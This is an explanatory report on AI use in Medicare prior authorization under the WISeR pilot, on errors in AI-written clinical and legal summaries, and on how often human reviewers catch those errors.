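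A private technology company handles the requests in each state. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. The company receives a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. It loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low quality scores reduce its pay. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its usual regional claims contractors for what their reviews cost and gives them no share of the savings.

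The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the program and began publishing them in September 2026. They include letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
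| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its denial patterns raised questions | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its portal was not working even after a one-month extension | None in the released records |

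The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but according to EFF's account of the records, one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved.

Large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, according to KFF, a far lower rate than Virtix's. A higher rate was likely for Virtix even with accurate reviews, because CMS chose the WISeR services where it suspected waste, and doctors were still learning what to submit. The comparison alone therefore can't show how many of Virtix's denials were wrong. CMS's doubts about the pattern are stronger evidence of a problem.

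*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a critic of the program, describes how a delay affected Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington with severe back pain. He saw his neurosurgeon in February, and on March 4 he got a denial for an injection. Edgerly couldn't drive or leave the house, and he canceled an anniversary cruise. His doctor appealed, and approval came on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection.

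The same report includes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. The hospitals had reason to dislike the new paperwork, but the CMS records also show long delays.

CMS defends WISeR as a way to reduce inappropriate care. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* quotes Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs the program, as saying it aims to do so "without delaying appropriate care." The concern about waste has some basis, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years and a Medicare advisory commission had flagged one of the covered spinal procedures as overused. Sutton acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

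### Finding the cause of a bad decision

Much of the documented trouble can be explained without AI. A software design fault in Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request see updates, so a request could stall when that person was out of the office. Zyter's missing letters and Innovaccer's unfinished portal look like ordinary failures of a rushed launch, and Genzeon's backlog may have come from software, staffing or both.

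About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request in Ohio until its software was ready. But in March, doctors there complained about long waits, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number needed to schedule a procedure and get paid. If Innovaccer was still approving every request, an AI system's medical judgment could not have caused those waits.

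Some denials look more like reading errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial of a spinal procedure cited numbness as the reason. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection and received a denial about the mid-back. Either a model or a tired reviewer could have misread the notes. To find out which, someone would need the file as the reviewer saw it, including any AI summary. The head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations.

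The payment rule is a separate problem that more accurate software would not fix. A company earns nothing from a denial that later becomes an approval, so its revenue depends on requests that doctors abandon or lose for good. Low quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. This incentive does not prove that a company denied valid requests in order to earn more.

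Little is public about the systems used in WISeR. CMS allows AI, machine learning or plain decision rules, so WISeR denials can't be treated as evidence about language models in particular. EFF requested records of tests for accuracy, bias and hallucinations, but its list of the records released so far includes contracts, status reports and company applications, and no such tests.

The head of Humata told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure excludes cases where the system or a reviewer decided the data did not support approval, so it does not measure wrongful denials.

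### What a fall in treatment can show

In October 2026, *JAMA* published the first study of WISeR's effects, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used a database of more than 300 million patient records to compare trends in the six pilot states with trends elsewhere, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

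Epidural steroid injections fell 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did showed no significant change, so the program probably caused the fall. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned the requirements or the companies fixed their systems.

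Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports raw figures showing that injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Much of the 15% depends on the assumption that injections in the pilot states would otherwise have kept pace with the rest of the country. Levin-Scherz also writes that the data were not limited to Medicare patients, while the University of Minnesota describes a study of traditional Medicare patients. If other patients were included, the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger than the study suggests.

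Medicare also cut its payment for skin substitutes on the day WISeR began, according to Think Global Health's *AI-driven pilot program delays access to care for Americans*. The cut was nationwide, so it should affect the comparison only if pilot states responded differently from others, and it could not explain the fall in injections.

The study can't show whether the denials were right, because a company that denied one request in seven at random would also reduce treatment by about 14% if nobody appealed or tried again. Some patients may have avoided a useless injection, while others were still waiting, had given up or gone elsewhere. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas for his injections. A New Jersey doctor described a patient who went to the hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived.

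Neprash says the key question, which she and Barnett can't yet answer, is whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary." To answer it, researchers would need to review patients' charts and follow their health after a denial. They would also need to compare prior authorization reviews done with and without AI to separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization itself.

### Why successful appeals are a poor error rate

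Critics of insurers often cite successful appeals as evidence of bad decisions. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to KFF, large insurers in 2025 reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

These percentages cover only the denials that somebody appealed. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* describes a former healthcare executive's analysis of limited data. In that analysis, patients or doctors appealed 7% of denied claims and won about two thirds of the appeals. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 70 appeals and about 47 reversals, and nobody would have checked on appeal whether the other 930 denials were correct.

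If all 930 unappealed denials were correct, only about 5% of the original denials would be wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be 67%, and if all of them were wrong, it would be 98%. The appeal results are consistent with all three figures. As with downcoded claims, the appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest, which would make 67% too high, but sick patients and busy offices also give up on some strong cases.

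An appeal can reverse a decision that was reasonable when the insurer made it. The back pain patient's doctor's office might forget to attach her therapy records and then include them with the appeal. The insurer would have decided fairly on an incomplete file, and the error would be the office's. Appeals also never reveal requests that the insurer wrongly approved, because nobody appeals an approval.

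Comparing insurers is difficult for the same reasons. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Centene may deny more valid requests, receive stronger appeals, or be more willing to reverse its decisions. Independent clinicians could better estimate the share of each insurer's denials that were wrong by reviewing a random sample, including denials that nobody appealed.

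### Cheaper reviews and automatic approvals

Mello and colleagues worry that AI could make a flawed process cheaper and therefore more common. Suppose a review costs an insurer $60, and one request in ten for a $400 treatment is denied. Denials save the insurer an average of $40 per request, so reviewing that treatment loses money. If AI reduces the cost of a review to $10, the insurer gains $30 per request and has a reason to start requiring approval. The insurer's calculation leaves out the doctor's time and the patient's wait.

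A June 2025 planning document released to EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport among services that CMS might add to WISeR. Sutton told KFF Health News that the agency was not currently considering changes to WISeR's list of services.

The same technology could shorten waits if insurers used it only to approve requests. Insurers already approve most requests, and a program could approve the clear ones in seconds, leaving clinicians more time for the rest. A mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money rather than leaving a patient in pain, as a mistaken denial can. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. Under their proposal, a medical professional would decide more complex requests without an AI summary of the file or an AI recommendation to deny.

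A typical patient might not get an answer much faster, because the median response in KFF's data was already about one day. Patients whose requests take weeks would benefit more, but their cases may be too complicated to approve automatically. A reviewer may also distrust a request because the software did not approve it, even if the software never recommends a denial.

Automatic approval also makes accurate requests more important. If a model wrongly writes that the back pain patient completed six weeks of therapy and the insurer's program approves the request, she gets her scan and nobody has a reason to open the chart. An insurer could detect such misstatements by checking a random sample of automatic approvals against the original therapy records.

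## Summarizing records

A model writing a discharge summary must decide which facts the next doctor will need, whereas the writer of a prior authorization request can look for the facts the insurer asks for. Studies that count errors in discharge summaries usually find more omissions than fabrications, and omissions are harder for readers to notice.

### From a long record to a short one

Summarizing a record means selecting the relevant material, reconciling notes that disagree, shortening what remains, and giving each statement's source, date and reason. A language model may do all of this in a single pass, but each step can introduce a different kind of error.

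Selection often starts before the model reads anything. Epic, which sells record software to hospitals, has a tool that picks a patient's recent notes and uses a model to summarize them. Syfrah's copy of a trial registration gives the limit as 30 notes or 24,000 characters, roughly 4,000 words. A drug reaction from five years ago can easily fall outside that limit. The registration is for a randomized trial with 284 physicians, described in UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, that tests whether the tool reduces their mental workload.

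Newer models accept much longer inputs, but some records still exceed their limits. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project in a British hospital group split very long records into pieces and had GPT-4 remove duplicated information before the final summary was written. If the model dropped a fact at that stage, the summary could not contain it.

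Records need reconciling because they contradict themselves. An old scan report may describe a patient's heart valve as moderately narrowed, while the cardiologist's latest assessment describes it as severely narrowed. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physician testing Epic's tool in San Diego found a summary that called the narrowing moderate when the assessment graded it as severe. Either word looks normal in a summary, but a severe case may need surgery.

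Summarizing tends to remove words that express doubt. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy." This change could keep a patient from getting the best antibiotic for years. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) describes the same weakness in a test on radiology reports, where models lost descriptions, locations and expressions of confidence more often than the names of diseases.

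Attribution errors give a true fact the wrong source or reason. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model summarized a simulated family-practice record and wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse, which is the most common reason for such an increase. The doctor had in fact raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

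A model can also fill a gap with a plausible detail. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) gave several open models a discharge report with the patient's age deleted for privacy. Qwen2.5 described him as 45 years old.

### Why omissions are harder to see

A reader can check a summary for fabrications one sentence at a time. To find omissions, the reader has to review the chart, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them, as Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR*. The 5,000 hospital stays in their data averaged about 580 sentences of notes, so a reader with a 30-sentence summary would check 30 sentences of summary for fabrications and about 580 sentences of notes for omissions.

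Most sentences in the notes don't belong in a summary. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare the notes with summaries written by doctors, about 64% of the sentences in the notes had no counterpart in the summaries. The checker looks for the few omitted sentences that should have been included.

The number of omissions also depends on who decides what is important. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to summarize several kinds of documents and GPT-5 to label the errors. GPT-5 labeled 9% of the source sentences as important and missing for short radiology reports, and 61% for long hospital records condensed to a tenth of their length. No summary that short could have included all of those sentences, so the 61% partly reflects how much GPT-5 counted as important. The share of summary sentences that the source didn't support varied much less, from 4% to 9%.

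Models can omit needed information even when they have room for it. Das, Ahmed and Sakib allowed each model 1,000 characters. Gemma 2 used 505 and LLaMA 617, but both left out the liver tests the patient needed after going home.

An error in a signed summary becomes part of the record that the next model reads, as with the mother's stroke that a scribe recorded as the patient's. A reviewer who checks the next summary against the record will find a signed document that supports the error, and could discover the mistake only by reading the original note. A fact omitted from the summary may also be lost if later software uses the summary and skips the older notes.

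### Counting errors sentence by sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the largest hand counts of these errors. Its 18 experiments each produced notes from 25 consultation transcripts, and most varied the instructions or workflow for GPT-4. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

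Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the notes. Comparing these percentages understates how much more common omissions were, because the denominators differ. The average note had about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions, so omissions were about nine times as common.

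Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Because 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions were major, they concluded that unsupported statements were more likely to cause harm. That is true per error, but there were so many more omissions that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 unsupported sentences.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If errors were independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contained at least one unsupported sentence would be:

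1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

Only 82 of the 191 sentences were fabrications in the strict sense. The others denied something that was true, mixed up topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. For fabrications alone, the same calculation gives about 17%.

Errors probably aren't independent, though. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts, then wrote the note from the list. This was supposed to improve accuracy, but it produced 54 unsupported sentences, more than a quarter of the total, while another experiment produced three. A model that misunderstands a conversation can also repeat the mistake in the history, the assessment and the plan. When errors cluster in some notes, more of the others have none, so the true share of notes with an unsupported sentence was probably below 36%.

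The pooled rates average results from good and bad prompts, so they don't describe any one product. Most of the consultations were mock, the model dates from 2023, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. In one experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions.

### Doctors and a model on the same hospital stays

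*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared discharge summary narratives by GPT-4 Turbo and by doctors for 100 patients. The model wrote its narratives from the notes on each patient's hospital stay. Twenty-two physicians then reviewed these and the ones by the patients' doctors, without knowing which was which. The table shows the average number of errors per narrative.

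| Error | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model left out about twice as much as the doctors. The difference in hallucinations could have been due to chance, and some of the doctors' apparent hallucinations may have been true facts they knew but had never written in the notes. Reviewers still rated the two sets about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's narratives shorter and more coherent but less comprehensive.

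Reviewers rated potential harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience and 4 means possible permanent harm. The model's errors and the doctors' errors both averaged about 1.35. Whole narratives scored 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the doctors, perhaps because the model's errors added up. The model made six of the eleven errors that scored 4 or more, and doctors made five. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

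The sample left out the hardest cases. It covered stays of three to six days with no transfer between specialties, and excluded patients whose notes were too long for the version of GPT-4 available when the study began. Summarizing a three-week stay means choosing from more material and dealing with more conflicting notes, so both the model and a tired doctor could do worse there.

### A pilot in daily use

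A Stanford hospital unit tested AI-written summaries in daily work from August to October 2025. An agent called MedAgentBrief, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a summary of each patient's stay every night, refined it and checked it for hallucinations. Doctors received the drafts by email and could use or ignore them. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

The pilot covered 384 discharges, and doctors used the model's text in 219 of them (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They rated 88 of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Two investigators then reviewed that summary and decided it posed no risk, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The doctors' burnout scores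 fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale.

Some summaries omitted information that the model did not have. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives as examples events that happened after the overnight draft and laboratory results stored outside the notes. In other cases the model failed to identify a detail as important. It also failed to convey some of the doctors' uncertainty about a diagnosis.

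Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, but the evidence for that is limited. The summaries were not compared with ones that doctors wrote alone. Doctors rated 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so there is little feedback on the drafts they rejected. According to the published paper, the omissions "were identifiable during physician review," but doctors could only report the omissions they noticed.

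Lin and colleagues, also at Stanford, searched more deliberately for omissions and found many more. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 real hospital stays. To flag likely omissions, they trained a separate program on years of doctors' summaries to predict which sentences a doctor would include. Two physicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each stay, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary.

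The pilot's doctors, by contrast, reported omissions in only a quarter of the summaries. Much of the gap probably comes from how hard people looked. In a preliminary experiment by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians without help found only about half of the omissions. The two projects also used different workflows, and one physician's agreement is a lenient test, especially when a model has written a short explanation for each candidate. But the physicians in the second study saw only ten candidates from this program per stay, so they may have missed other omissions.

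### Other studies of hospital records

In the San Diego test of Epic's tool, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of recent patients' notes, and Kahl and colleagues counted 46 reports of missing information but only five of hallucinated or wrong information. One summary left out that a patient was being evaluated for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes given to the model. Another 27 comments concerned the tool's input limit, which in one case limited a summary to two notes. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, so these counts are a poor guide to current versions.

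A Dutch hospital compared 292 discharge summaries by GPT-4o with the ones doctors had written for the same patients (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*). The total scores were the same, but only because the model's higher scores for brevity made up for its lower scores for completeness. Its summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the doctors'. Both reviewers trusted 85% of the model's summaries and 96% of the doctors'. The model's 20 least complete summaries most often left out the course of the illness (10 cases) or the plan for further care (9).

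The Dutch reviewers noticed no hallucinations, but without the full record they would have had trouble detecting a plausible invented detail. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Medication and allergies look like weak points in model-written summaries. In Deschepper (2026), *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, 31 Belgian clinicians checked summaries of 30 altered discharge letters. Missing information was the most common error in every section, and the medication section had the lowest accuracy and the most hallucinations. In Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, family doctors rated GPT-4.1's discharge reports at a Spanish hospital 8.14 out of 10, compared with 7.30 for hospital doctors' reports. They gave the model lower marks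 for allergies because its standard phrases left unclear whether anyone had confirmed that the patient had none. The raters knew who had written each report, and the tool's developer took part in the study, so the overall preference deserves some caution.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) at New York University gave junior doctors three minutes to edit each model-written and human-written summary from 100 hospital stays. Unlike in some other studies, senior doctors judged the model's summaries more complete than the human ones, but they also found that more invented content remained in the model's summaries after editing.

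Carenzo and colleagues asked whether the doctor would sign the summary in each of nine test cases. The answer was yes in three cases, yes with minor changes in five and no in one. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often a summary would be unacceptable.

ChatEHR is a Stanford system that lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimate that ChatEHR summaries in routine use contained an average of 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. They used an automated method that splits each summary into single claims and looks for each one in the record. This method checks only claims that appear in the summary, so it cannot count omissions.

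There is less evidence on newer models. In the radiology test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had low hallucination rates, and most of the hallucinations were added advice or reasoning rather than invented diseases. But the models only had to rephrase the conclusion of one report, so they had little to select and no years of notes to reconcile.

### False details already in the record

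A model can also repeat a falsehood in its input. For a 2025 paper in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and gave them to six models. They counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the settings. A prompt that warned against the problem cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

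The 50% to 82% range is not an estimate of how often summaries are wrong, because these descriptions differ from real records and the test differs from summarizing. The planted disease did not exist, so a model could in principle have recognized it as false. A real chart more often contains a real disease that belongs to another patient or to the patient's mother. A model can't detect that error from medical knowledge alone, although other notes in a long chart may contradict it. The test also penalized models for treating the planted detail as genuine and building on it, whereas repeating what the source contains is part of a summarizer's job.

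It does suggest that models seldom point out errors in their input. A useful summary would flag a diagnosis that appears in only one note and conflicts with the test results. A more realistic evaluation would insert a wrong but ordinary diagnosis into a long chart and measure whether the summary repeats it, omits it or flags the conflict.

### Two warnings from practice

In July 2025 *Fortune* reported that a London man without diabetes had been invited to a diabetic eye screening. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary for his family practice that wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and suspected heart disease, along with a made-up hospital in "Health City." The practice blamed human error, saying a staff member had noticed the mistakes but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

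An unnecessary eye screening does little harm, but the same false diagnosis could have led to drugs or affected an insurance application. The diagnosis in his record was enough to prompt the invitation, so a summary can cause action even when no doctor relies on it. The invitation also gave him a chance to discover the error, whereas a patient whose summary leaves out a real diagnosis gets no letter that might reveal the omission.

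In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health system had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks of chat tools. The department's clinicians could use two such tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, with patient information. The warning was not about a particular injured patient, but without a way to collect reports, the department would have trouble knowing whether a wrong summary had hurt anyone.

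### Asylum interviews and social care

Much less evidence exists on summaries of legal records. In 2025, the UK Home Office published a test of a tool that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot.

That figure combines two faults, so it doesn't show how many summaries contained false statements. Omissions could be especially damaging in asylum cases, where the decision may depend on whether the applicant's account is detailed and consistent. A summary that drops dates and places can make a detailed account look vague.

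In social care, the main published concern is bias in the summaries. Kahl and colleagues had noted one summary that left out a woman's premenstrual disorder even though her doctor had changed her medication for it, but a single case can't show whether a model treats women differently. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took real case notes on 617 older people, made a second version of each with the person's gender changed, and had models summarize both.

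When summarizing notes that were identical except for the person's gender, Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and in stronger terms than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Councils use these records to decide how much care a person gets, so a woman could receive less help because of the model her council chose. A social worker who checked her summary against her notes might miss the bias, because the summary could be biased without containing anything false.

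## What human and automated checks catch and miss

Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, had training, a written policy and a citation review to keep AI errors out of its filings. It still filed an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case on April 9, 2026, that contained AI hallucinations. Opposing lawyers found the errors.

The partner responsible, Andrew Dietderich, described the safeguards in a letter to the judge on April 18. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes much of it. The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and the firm tracks completion. The firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything." It also has rules for reviewing legal citations, whether or not anyone used AI.

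Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes Dietderich admitting that the AI policies "were not followed." He added that the citation review missed both the AI errors and other errors that seemed at least partly human. The motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers. Some of these fixed ordinary formatting slips rather than AI errors.

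The rule to verify everything failed because it depended on the person using the AI, who apparently didn't follow it. The citation review should have worked anyway, since a reviewer who looks up every citation doesn't need to know how the draft was written. That makes its failure more worrying, and the public accounts don't explain it. The reviewer may have skipped the lookups, run out of time on an emergency motion, or checked only the format. The letter also didn't name the AI program (Insurance Journal, 2026).

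One incident also can't show how good the firm's review usually is. Judging that requires a catch rate, the share of the errors present that a check finds. The review may have caught many AI errors in other filings without anyone outside the firm hearing about them.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

Researchers can measure a catch rate by giving reviewers drafts with known errors. The best-known such experiment with language models tested a related task, answering patients' messages. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the design. Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them.

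Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the four errors in the AI's drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

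Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that somebody checked a draft, as the brief in *Farris* also showed.

All 20 doctors received drafts, so the experiment can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes when writing alone. A hurried doctor without a draft might also have taken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug.

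*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The trial tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For one of the two groups, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

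Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the three cases without planted errors were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

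However, the comparison group received correct advice, so some of the gap could come from those doctors being helped rather than from the others being misled. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. Diagnosis also differs from checking paperwork, although a doctor who signs a discharge summary drafted by a model must likewise decide whether to believe it.

There is less evidence from the tasks themselves. Junior doctors at New York University left more invented content in the model's summaries than in the human-written ones, and unaided clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' experiment found only about half of the omissions. Comparable experiments with lawyers checking AI-drafted briefs are hard to find, so most of what is known about such checks comes from court records, which leave out the errors lawyers caught.

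### Why reviewers miss errors

Most of what a reviewer reads is correct, and people get worse at looking for errors when they rarely find any. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their experiment, even though more than a fifth of their drafts contained an error. Errors can be much rarer in practice. When Liu and colleagues compared legal documents drafted by several ChatGPT models, only 1.23% of the citations from the best version of GPT-4o were false. A reviewer of those documents would look up about 80 correct citations for every false one. This rate doesn't describe current products, but it shows how a better model can make review more tedious.

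Errors are harder to notice in a model's draft because the model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. A tired lawyer's draft may have an awkward sentence or a missing page number where the lawyer was unsure, and a senior colleague learns to look there. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that ordinary proofreading skills don't work well on AI drafts because the writing is so smooth.

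Proper checking is also slow. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students mark every unsupported or wrong statement in 200 short patient summaries. Each student needed 70 hours, or 21 minutes per summary, although no source text was longer than about 4,000 characters. A simple check would be faster, since the students had to mark exact words and sort them into categories, but the junior doctors at New York University had only three minutes to edit each summary of a hospital stay.

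A clinic that pays for an AI tool to save time is unlikely to give its doctors 21 minutes to check its output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose tool gave staff more to read because it drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, Patient Care, 2026).

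Sometimes the reviewer can't access the source. Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query and that free ones have gaps, so a tenant without a lawyer may be unable to check a citation that the landlord's lawyer could check quickly. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal there could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search."

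Finally, reading a draft first can change what the reviewer looks for. A doctor who opens the child's message with no draft has to ask what could cause these symptoms, but one who has just read a reassuring reply about stomach bugs may only ask whether the reply sounds right, which it does. Reviewers may keep trusting a draft even when someone directly challenges it. Advocate describes a case called *Campos*, in which a lawyer cited decisions that her AI had invented. When the opposing lawyer objected that he couldn't find them, she accused him of incompetence.

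### Whether expertise solves the problem

The results above suggest that experts do not reliably notice when a model is wrong, though many organizations rely on them to do so. The doctors in both experiments were qualified, those in Pakistan had been trained for this problem, and few law firms have more expertise than Sullivan & Cromwell. Experts also miss planted errors in text that people wrote. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted in a paper.

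Some evidence also supports expert review. *For the record*, an overview of research on voice software for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition software makes errors by mishearing words, which often produces sentences that make no sense. A reviewer can spot these without checking a source, and a doctor may also remember the conversation. When a sentence is fluent but false, a reviewer who wasn't in the room has neither advantage.

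The 75 healthcare professionals in the New York study used only 19.4% of the AI's message drafts. This suggests they didn't accept drafts blindly, although it doesn't show that the drafts they rejected were the ones with errors.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) suggests that legal experts can recognize a bad citation when their whole task is to look for one. Three analysts with litigation experience judged whether particular citations supported the claims attached to them, and their answers matched the expected ones 84% to 88% of the time. The test was small, with 23 citations from each of two collections, and one answer was much more common than the other, which makes high agreement easier.

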